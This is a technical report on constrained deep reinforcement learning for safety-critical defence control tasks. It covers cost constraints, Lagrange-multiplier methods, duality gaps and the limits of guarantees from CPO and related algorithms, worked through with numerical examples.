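# Constrained deep reinforcement learning for safety-critical defence tasks: how constraints are enforced and where guarantees break down

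## Policies, costs and kinds of safety limit

Constrained deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something, such as a ship, an aircraft or a schedule, so that it does its task well while keeping some measure of harm within a limit the designer sets. It is part of a wider field called safe reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, and does not rule out harmful behaviour that earns a high score. The tasks in this report are scheduling a fleet's defences against incoming threats, steering vessels through shared waters and flying military aircraft. One bad run can mean the loss of a ship or crew, so whoever approves such a controller has to know what a limit covers and when it stops holding.

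### Learning by trial and error

At each step the controller observes the state of its environment (for a vessel, its position, heading and speed, and the tracks of its neighbours) and takes an action, such as a change of rudder. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. Here it is a neural network that usually gives each possible action a probability instead of selecting one. The environment then moves to a new state, and the training program records a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a harbour crossing. The standard mathematical model of this process, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

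Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ],

where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce, good luck and bad luck included. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

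Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly. They run the current policy for a while, record what happened, and estimate for each action its advantage, meaning how much better things went than they usually go from that state under that policy. Then they shift the network's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. The difficulty is the size of the shift, because a batch of data describes the policy that produced it, and a large step based on that batch can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Let w_t be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A_t the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

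min( w_t · A_t , clip(w_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_t ),

with ε at, say, 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more probable, pushing it further gains nothing, so the program can pass over the same batch several times without running away from it. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint the average was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. Several constrained methods build on PPO, so it is worth being clear that ε restricts how far the policy moves in one update. It has no bearing on how much harm the policy does.

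### Why a penalty is a poor way to state a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning represents harm as a cost, which is recorded at each step separately from the reward. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test environments, for example, gives a robot a cost of 1 for each step on which it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a permitted region, but its cost for flying too high grows with the height above the threshold. A limit on the first kind of cost restricts how long a breach lasts, regardless of its severity, while a limit on the second also restricts its severity.

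Harm can be discouraged by subtracting it from the reward and training on r − w·c, where r is the reward, c is the cost and w is a fixed weight. This is reasonable when harm is one preference among several. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) accepts this use, although it argues at length against fixed penalties. It objects to using a penalty in place of a requirement. For example, a naval authority can decide that a vessel may breach its separation distance at most once in a hundred crossings. That limit alone does not determine w, because the right weight also depends on how the environment behaves, which is unknown to begin with.

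An experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how sensitive training can be to the penalty weight. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region smaller than the circle. With a weight of 1, it collected its reward but ran up massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs to a minimum but never learned to earn any reward. A usable value may lie between the two, but testing each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an example from ordinary deep learning in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A methodical search took seven runs to find an acceptable weight, while a method that worked directly with the requirement took one.

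There may also be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. In a small example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 (0.5 stands in for their general limit). The answer is x = 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight w changes the task to minimising cos x + w·sin x. That curve bulges upward in the middle, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range and never at 30°. For w below 1 it is at 90°, which breaks the limit. For w above 1 it is at 0°, which easily meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective.

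The bulge in that curve disappears if a policy may choose its actions at random, because the achievable combinations of reward and cost then form a convex set. Some penalty weight then does correspond to the limit, but policies that violate the limit may score equally well under that weight. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task in which a vehicle must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. The designer could reward presence in each region with a fixed weight. If the weights differ, the best policy never visits the region with the smaller one. If they are equal, visiting only one region scores exactly as well as sharing time between both, so training may not settle on a policy that meets both requirements. This is about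 as simple as a patrol task gets, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to unusual cases.

Ramirez and colleagues also make a point about accountability, which seems at least as important for defence work as the mathematics. Lowering w relaxes the safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who raises a stated limit has to do so openly.

### The constrained Markov decision process

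The alternative is to leave cost out of the reward altogether and state the limit as a limit. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name, defines an expected total cost in the same way as the expected total reward,

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ],

and then poses the problem

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit, the largest cost that the designer allows. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets them all is feasible, and so is a problem that has at least one such policy. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, and much of the field has gone that way.

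When the model is known and the states are few, linear programming solves a CMDP exactly. Ships and aircraft have continuous states and imperfectly known dynamics, so neural networks are trained by trial and error instead. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports Altman's result that an optimal policy may have to choose at random to meet its limits exactly. Suppose there is a single decision between a cautious action with reward 0 and cost 0 and a bold one with reward 1 and cost 2, and d = 1. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, which makes its expected cost exactly 1, although half of its episodes cost 2.

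The discount factor applies to cost as well as reward, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 300 counts in J_C for about 5 per cent as much as a collision at the start. Harm on a voyage or a flight often comes late, and a designer who wants it to count in full has to leave the cost undiscounted or choose d with the discount in mind.

### Average, tail and state-wise constraints

The limit J_C(π) ≤ d is an average constraint, which restricts cost averaged over many episodes. Suppose d = 1, with no discounting. Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B incurs 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the remaining one. Both average 1 per episode, so both satisfy the limit.

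| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |
| Episodes that cost more than 1 | none | 1 in 100 |
| Episodes with any cost at all | all | 1 in 100 |

Both policies meet the average constraint exactly, so a training method that uses only J_C cannot distinguish between them. That may be acceptable if the cost measures minutes of delay, but not if a cost of 100 represents the loss of a ship.

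A tail constraint restricts the bad episodes themselves, in one of two ways. The first limits how often an episode may exceed the allowed cost, by requiring that the probability of a total cost above 1 be at most δ. The second limits the average cost of the worst episodes. This average, shown in the third row of figures from the bottom, is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Kushwaha and colleagues trace it to portfolio management, where it is used to cap the expected loss in the worst few per cent of cases. A policy can satisfy the first constraint and still have a high CVaR. With δ = 0.05, policy B meets the first constraint because only 1 per cent of its episodes exceed the allowed cost, but its CVaR for the worst 1 per cent is 100. If the bad episode were a hundred times worse, the CVaR would be 10,000 and policy B would still meet the first constraint.

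A state-wise constraint requires the cost c(s_t, a_t) to stay at or below some bound at every step t of every episode. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses collision avoidance for cars as its example, a requirement that concerns only the present state and allows no budget. If no step may incur any cost, the comparison between the policies reverses, because policy A now breaks the rule in every episode and policy B in one out of a hundred. Which policy is safer therefore depends on what the designer chose to limit.

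When chance events such as gusts or waves affect the outcome of an action, the cost at the next step is random and may have no upper bound. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction of a state-wise constraint at every step impractical for that reason. Researchers then weaken the requirement, either by asking that it hold with high probability or by limiting only the expected cost at each step. The expected cost is an average over many episodes at the same step, so limiting it still permits rare large violations, as a limit on J_C does.

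Some of these constraints can be converted into others, which is useful because tools for average constraints are much more common. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven formulations and how they relate. For instance, a limit on total cost that must hold in every episode becomes a state-wise constraint if one tracks the cost so far and allows each step to use only what remains of the budget. With a budget of 1 and 0.4 already used, the next step may cost at most 0.6.

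An average constraint can also be used to limit a probability. Let the cost be 1 at each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an average constraint with d = 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1 per cent. But the average constraint is stricter than the probability limit. If policy B's bad episode consists of 100 unsafe steps, its probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so the average constraint would reject a policy that the probability limit accepts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an average limit with a suitable cost implies the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

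In theory, setting the cost limit d to 0 turns an average constraint into a state-wise one. Costs are never negative, so if their average is exactly zero, an episode incurs no cost with probability one. However, in the comparison of algorithms in *GUARD* (2023), methods that work with average constraints had difficulty reaching zero violations even with the cost limit at zero.

The appropriate kind of constraint depends on the task. A fleet-defence scheduler assigns defensive resources to threats and decides when to use them. It mostly needs to limit totals over an engagement, such as the resources spent or the time a ship is left without cover. Average constraints suit these totals, but an acceptable average can still include one disastrous engagement in a hundred, so tail constraints matter too. For a vessel, the main limit is its distance from other vessels, obstacles and shallow water,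 which must be maintained at every moment. Aircraft have a minimum height, a minimum separation, and bounds on speed and structural load. Kushwaha and colleagues write the height limit for a drone as z_min ≤ z_t ≤ z_max at every step t, where the lower bound keeps it clear of the ground and the upper bound keeps it within airspace rules. Designers often enforce such limits outside the policy, using a shield that blocks forbidden actions or a safety filter that changes a proposed action as little as possible.

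### What a guarantee has to state

In this report, a guarantee is a proved statement that a constraint holds, together with the assumptions of the proof. Papers use the word loosely. To understand a particular guarantee, a reader needs to know which quantity it bounds, when the bound applies, with what probability, and under what assumptions.

The table for policies A and B shows why it matters which quantity a guarantee bounds. Both policies satisfy J_C(π) ≤ 1, but proving this does not establish whether the worst episodes have a cost of 1 or 100.

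Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing. A method that adjusts the weight on cost during training typically belongs to the second group. Achiam and colleagues point out that only its final policy is assured of meeting the limit, not the intermediate ones. This may be acceptable for a policy that learns entirely in simulation, because violations during training do no real damage. The classification leaves out deployment, however, since training and convergence both refer to the environment in which the policy learned. Ramirez and colleagues remark, about deep learning in general, that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data, and real seas and real opponents are demanding examples of new data.

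A safety claim about a policy should state both the probability that an episode violates the limit and how confident anyone can be of that figure, since test results can mislead. Suppose that each episode under policy B independently has a 1 per cent chance of being high-cost, and that an evaluator runs 50 test episodes. The chance of seeing no cost at all is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. More often than not, then, the evaluator would record an average cost of zero for a policy whose true average is 1.

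Guarantees usually fail because an assumption behind them does not hold. Common assumptions are that the problem is feasible, the model of the environment is accurate, the controller observes the true state, and the training program finds the optimum. Sometimes the program differs from the mathematics in the proof. Achiam and colleagues claim that Constrained Policy Optimization nearly satisfies the constraints at every update. Wachi and colleagues leave its safety entry blank, both for training and for convergence, probably because the proof concerns an exact update and the program that trains the network only approximates it. Achiam and colleagues themselves recommend a safety margin to allow for the difference.

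## Holding average cost down with a Lagrange multiplier

A fixed penalty fails partly because nobody knows the right weight beforehand. The usual way to train under an average constraint is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight during training, raising it while the policy's average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The method adds little computation and works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. However, its guarantees mostly concern averages over many policies, whereas a ship or aircraft normally runs a single policy.

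### From a limit to a moving penalty

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

L can stand in for the constrained problem if λ is chosen after the policy to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest possible L is the plain reward J_R, reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the best feasible one.

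Training alternates between the two choices. It holds λ still and improves the policy, then holds the policy still and adjusts λ. For a given λ the term λd is constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward at each step. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and a step of size α in the direction that lowers L gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d)).

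The maximum stops λ from going negative, which would reward harm. If no policy can meet the limit, λ simply keeps climbing.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) built this scheme into an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the total reward that will follow. RCPO trains both networks on r − λc. It changes the critic fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest, so that λ is nearly constant while the policy adapts to it. The critic can only learn discounted sums, but a designer may want to limit something else, such as a robot's average torque. RCPO therefore trains the policy on the discounted cost but updates λ using the quantity the designer limited, measured over whole episodes.

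The proof that RCPO converges to a feasible policy relies on the strong assumption that the policy at every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the limit. This is plausible for torque, since a robot can always apply none. It is less obvious for a vessel in traffic, where training might settle on an unsafe way of steering that any small change would make worse, even though a very different way would be safe. The proof also doesn't establish how much reward the feasible policy earns.

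Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25 per cent. Three met the limit and three ended slightly above it, at 25.2, 26 and 26.7 per cent. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, a fixed penalty weight of 0.1 produced no useful movement and a weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8 per cent, while RCPO earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7 per cent. On the two-legged walker, RCPO did worse than training with no penalty, which already met the limit and earned 3,364. RCPO earned 592 and ended just over the limit, perhaps because the penalty led the policy into poor behaviour early in training and it never recovered.

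PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used as a baseline in their benchmark, applies the same idea to PPO. It estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, then increases the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage using PPO's updates, which limit how far the policy changes. After each batch of episodes, it updates λ using their average cost. A large λ can make policy updates too large, so some versions divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 9, reward then has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9.

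### Lag, oscillation and a better controller

Suppose d = 25, α = 0.05, λ starts at 0, and four successive batches have average costs of 45, 35, 20 and 10.

| Batch | Average cost | Cost minus limit | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 10 | −15 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The worst policy, in batch 1, receives no penalty because λ rises only after the program has measured an excess. By batch 3 the cost is within the limit, but λ is still 1.25 and pushes the cost down to 10, which probably lowers the reward. λ then falls for as long as the cost stays below 25. When the cost rises above 25 again, λ is too low to keep it within the limit, and the cycle repeats.

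The final λ of 0.5 is just α times the sum of all the differences so far, 0.05 × (20 + 10 − 5 − 15). Control engineers call this integral control and know that it overshoots when badly tuned. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the other two terms of a standard industrial controller, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

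λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here Δ is the current difference J_C − d. I is the running total of those differences, which the program keeps from falling below zero. D is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is essentially the ordinary update.

With K_P = K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0, the four costs in the table would give λ = 2.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0. The penalty peaks after the first batch over the limit and falls to zero by the fourth batch. In real training the later costs would change too, since they depend on λ. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the limit. For example, if the cost rose from 15 to 22, still within the limit, the term would add 7·K_D to λ.

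The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards and incur cost by touching them. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. On one task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, Stooke and colleagues set cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Costs oscillated with K_I = 0.01 alone, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation. On a second task, with a limit of 50, they varied K_I widely and averaged four runs at each setting. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high until K_I reached 0.1. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training whenever K_I was below 0.1.

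Speeding up the ordinary update worked less well. At K_I = 0.1 the cost oscillations disappeared, but λ swung between extremes and the robot collected less reward.

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right λ ten times larger, so constants that suited the old rewards no longer suit the new ones. Stooke and colleagues also addressed this problem, by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning then went almost identically for reward scales that differed by a factor of 100.

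The results of a later comparison were more mixed. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares twelve methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, and reports how many training epochs each took to get back within the limit after a violation. PID control recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it took an average of 8.9 epochs, against 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. But on PointGoal, a navigation task, PID control earned a reward of only 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID control has three constants to set, and values that suit walking may not suit navigation.

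Their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), strengthens λ only while the policy is over the limit. The effective multiplier becomes

λ + f·max(0, J_C − d) / ‖∇J_C‖²,

where f is a fraction between 0 and 1 and ∇J_C is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters. Where the cost hardly responds to the parameters, the correction is strong. Where it responds steeply, the correction is gentle, so that the policy does not overshoot. CSPO recovered in 3.1 epochs on PointGoal, against 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and in 2.3 against 20.7 for a one-legged hopping robot. Over the last 100 epochs its average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian's was above 25 on four. Quick recovery did not always mean fewer violations, though. On the PointButton task CSPO had 104, against 83 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, PID control earned about 40 per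 cent more reward than CSPO and still met the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues then varied the starting value of λ and its learning rate. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high starting value often produced an overcautious policy, and a low one could cause long violations or oscillating costs. The learning rate also markedly affected how far costs swung. CSPO was less sensitive to both, although a starting value of 0.1 still left it too cautious to use its whole cost budget. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and tested PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the difference. PPO-Lagrangian's sensitivity itself seems real, because Stooke and colleagues found the same when they varied K_I.

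So the designer no longer has to guess the penalty weight, but still has to guess α and the starting λ. These guesses do less harm. A badly chosen α can ruin a training run, but it doesn't change the limit d that the designer set, so anyone can still check the trained policy against d.

### When some multiplier gives the right answer

Searching for λ makes sense only if some value of it leads to the best feasible reward, P*. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. D(λ) is never lower than P*, because the best feasible policy gives L a value of at least P*. The smallest D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is D*, and the difference D* − P* is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, a search over the single number λ finds the best feasible reward exactly. The earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 has a gap of about 0.37, so no penalty weight solves it.

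Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and averaging the frequencies of any two policies gives the frequencies of some third policy. If one cost limit allows a reward of 4 and another allows 10, a limit halfway between them must therefore allow at least 7. When the best reward is plotted against the limit, the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The right λ is the slope of that curve at d, which is the extra reward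 that one more unit of permitted cost would allow.

This holds for the set of all possible policies, of which a neural network can represent only some. Suppose that the network can match any policy to within ε, where ε is the largest total difference in action probabilities at any state. Paternain and colleagues show that solving for λ then falls short of P* by at most

(B_R + λ′·B_C)·ε/(1 − γ),

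where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ′ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most one step's largest reward plus λ′ times one step's largest cost, which is small over a long episode.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks are less flexible than this because they usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot put half its probability on hard port rudder and half on hard starboard. It has to centre the distribution somewhere between the two or spread it widely.

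Imperfect training adds a further error. The convergence theorem assumes that, for every λ, the learning algorithm gets within some fixed distance δ of the highest possible L, but nobody knows δ for a deep network. Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of this error on a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved exactly for the best policy at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step for each update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero.

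Sampling noise also affects λ, because the program only has an estimate of J_C. Policy B, with its one episode in a hundred that costs 100, is exactly at its limit of 1, so λ should stay constant. But about 60 per cent of 50-episode batches contain no costly episode and lower λ by α, while the rest raise it by α or more. The noise increases as the harm becomes rarer and more severe. Bigger batches and smoothing reduce it, but smoothing also delays the response.

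### The right average and the wrong policy

Even with no duality gap, perfect optimisation and exact measurements, the last policy may still break the limit. Suppose that d = 25 and only two policies are available. The bold one earns 10 at an expected cost of 40, and the cautious one earns 4 at an expected cost of 10. Their scores are

bold: 10 − λ·(40 − 25) = 10 − 15λ,
cautious: 4 − λ·(10 − 25) = 4 + 15λ.

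They tie at λ = 0.2, where both score 7. The best feasible solution is to toss a fair coin before each episode and run the bold policy on heads and the cautious one on tails, which earns 7 at an average cost of exactly 25. The duality gap is therefore zero, and λ = 0.2 is the right multiplier. But neither policy alone is the solution, since the bold one exceeds the cost limit and the cautious one earns only 4. At λ = 0.2 every mixture of the two also scores 7, so maximising the Lagrangian does not single out the equal mixture.

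A learner that always picks the policy with the higher score never settles on one policy. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it picks the bold policy, and λ rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.25. Then it picks the cautious policy, and λ falls back to 0.1. This cycle can repeat forever, with an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 7, but the final policy costs either 40 or 10, depending on when training stops. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 0.2, but the learner still alternates. A neural network changes gradually, so it would drift between the two behaviours instead of jumping, but its final policy would still depend on when training stopped.

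Someone could save both policies and toss the coin before each mission. The authority that approves the controller would then have to accept a policy with an expected cost of 40 for half of all missions.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this difficulty is general, since methods that adjust λ need not converge to an optimal policy. Their remedy is to keep adjusting λ after training. During training, the network receives many different values of λ as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for each. In use, the controller starts at λ = 0, runs for a fixed number of steps, measures what it has accumulated, updates λ and repeats the process. They prove that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, and that the reward is close to the best possible if α is small. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements.

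Applied to the two policies with α = 0.01 and one episode between updates, their method would run the bold policy twice and then alternate. The average cost would be 28 after ten episodes and 25.3 after a hundred, approaching the limit from above. This suits a patrol that lasts for months but offers little to a crew on their first voyage, because the controller starts with its boldest behaviour and the guarantee covers only the average over an endless run. The controller also has to measure its own costs at sea. Fuel use is easy to measure, but a vessel may never have a record of how close it came to an undetected boat.

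### Making the last policy count

The alternative is to change the training so that the policies themselves settle down. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, published in September 2026, prove results about the final policy instead of an average over training. They build on earlier work that adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, and the other, (τ/2)·λ², discourages large multipliers. Written for costs, the update becomes

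λ ← (1 − ατ)·λ + α·(J_C − d),

which the program then keeps between zero and a fixed maximum. A little of λ leaks away at every step, and this damps the cycle.

The bonus for randomness breaks the tie at λ = 0.2 in favour of an even mixture of the two policies, so the modified problem has a single solution for the learner to settle on. At that solution λ stops changing, so J_C − d = τλ. The expected cost is about 25.2 with τ = 1 and about 25.02 with τ = 0.1. The policy is stable but slightly over its limit, so the designer has to lower d a little to compensate. Making τ very small reduces the excess but also weakens the damping.

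Tran and colleagues reduce the training that such a guarantee requires. When the states and actions are few enough to list, their analysis requires a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error in reward and cost, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in earlier analysis. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times. They also extend the guarantee to large state spaces, but only for policies that compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features that describe the problem well. In their experiment on a small synthetic problem, the modified method was stable and the ordinary one oscillated more. Other researchers have covered more general policies, but they assume that noisy gradient estimates keep making progress towards the global optimum, which nobody can check for a deep network trained in a ship simulator.

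### What zero violation costs

Learning a policy that stays within a cost limit takes more data than learning one that may slightly exceed it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) presents an algorithm for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where no step costs more than 1. If the learned policy may exceed the limit d by ε and fall short of the best reward by ε, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is as many as learning with no constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit, the algorithm needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the difference between d and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

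The second figure is H²/ζ² times the first. With H = 100, d = 25 and a lowest achievable cost of 10, ζ is 15 and the factor is about 44. If even the safest policy costs 24, ζ is 1 and the factor is 10,000. A limit close to the lowest achievable cost therefore takes far more data to learn to meet. This is because the algorithm achieves zero violation by training against a limit somewhat below d, so that estimation errors do not push the true cost above d, and a small ζ leaves little room for that margin. Designers who use deep networks can also train against a lower limit, but they have no formula for how much lower it should be.

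Liu and colleagues assume the program can list every state. A vessel described by six quantities, each rounded to 20 values, has 64 million possible states. Their algorithm also mixes policies from many rounds of updates, so the figures do not apply to the single network left at the end of training. Zero violation here means only that the expected cost is at most d, so the coin toss between the bold and cautious policies would count as zero violation.

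## Limiting violations at each update and in the worst episodes

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after a policy has exceeded its limit, and the limit applies to an average over episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) addresses the first problem by predicting whether each new policy will stay within the limit before adopting it, so the limit should hold throughout training. Other methods address the second by restricting how often, or how badly, individual episodes violate the constraint. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but it relies on quantities that a training program can only estimate.

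### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The obvious way to keep every policy within the limit is to test each candidate first, but that would take a new batch of episodes per candidate. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, instead predicts a candidate's cost from episodes that the current policy π_k has already produced. With A_R and A_C as the advantages of an action for reward and for cost, both relative to π_k, each update looks for the policy π that solves

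maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where the states come from the current policy and the actions from the candidate. The middle line is the predicted cost. The last line uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and confines the search to a trust region around the current policy. For a sense of scale, suppose a policy draws rudder angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5°. A divergence of δ = 0.01 then lets the mean angle move by about 0.7°.

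The trust region matters because the prediction leaves out the fact that a changed policy also reaches different states. For example, a vessel that turns slightly later in each encounter soon meets traffic in positions that are rare in the old data. This effect is negligible for small policy changes but can make the prediction useless for large ones.

Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the reward and cost expressions, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess. The simplified problem is

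maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Reward and cost become linear in x. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so the KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation, where H is its matrix of second derivatives.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step can have length at most 1. Let g = (3, 4), b = (0, 5) and d = 25, and suppose the current policy's cost is 22. The best step for reward alone is (0.6, 0.8), which gains 5 but raises the predicted cost to 26. CPO instead takes the step (0.8, 0.6), which gains 4.8 and raises the predicted cost to 25, the limit. CPO still uses multipliers to find this step, but it computes them from scratch at every update, so they cannot lag behind the policy. It then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it if the estimated cost or divergence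 is too high.

Sometimes no permitted step meets the limit. If the current policy has a cost of 32, for example, the lowest predicted cost that a permitted step can reach is 27. CPO then takes a recovery step, here (0, −1), which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. From 27, a permitted step can meet the limit, so the next update can return to the ordinary problem.

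### What the bound allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy which solves the original problem, before the linear and quadratic approximations, satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in each state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts a cost per step into a total, and the other reflects how a small change in behaviour shifts the states the policy visits later.

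With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a bound of d + 140 rules nothing out. Much of this looseness comes from the long horizon, since with γ = 0.9 the same δ and ε give an excess of only 1.3.

The proof is still useful for understanding small steps. As δ falls, the permitted excess shrinks at least as fast as √δ, provided ε does not grow, and ε is zero for a policy that does not change. The bound is also measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost, so small excesses do not add up from one update to the next. But reducing the permitted excess from 140 to 1 with ε still at 0.1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and the mean rudder angle could then move by only about 0.005° per update. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably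 never exceeds the limit if training starts from a feasible policy. It adds a penalty for divergence to the predicted cost, but they set it aside because its steps are too small when γ is close to 1.

Actual training runs also depart from the proof. Nobody can compute ε for a ship simulator, because it is a maximum over every state, including those no episode has reached. The program solves the simplified problem, and its final check uses sampled estimates. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the bound ignores errors in estimating the advantages and expected costs. The bound also doesn't cover recovery steps. There is therefore good reason to expect small violations from a run of CPO, but no guarantee that they will be small.

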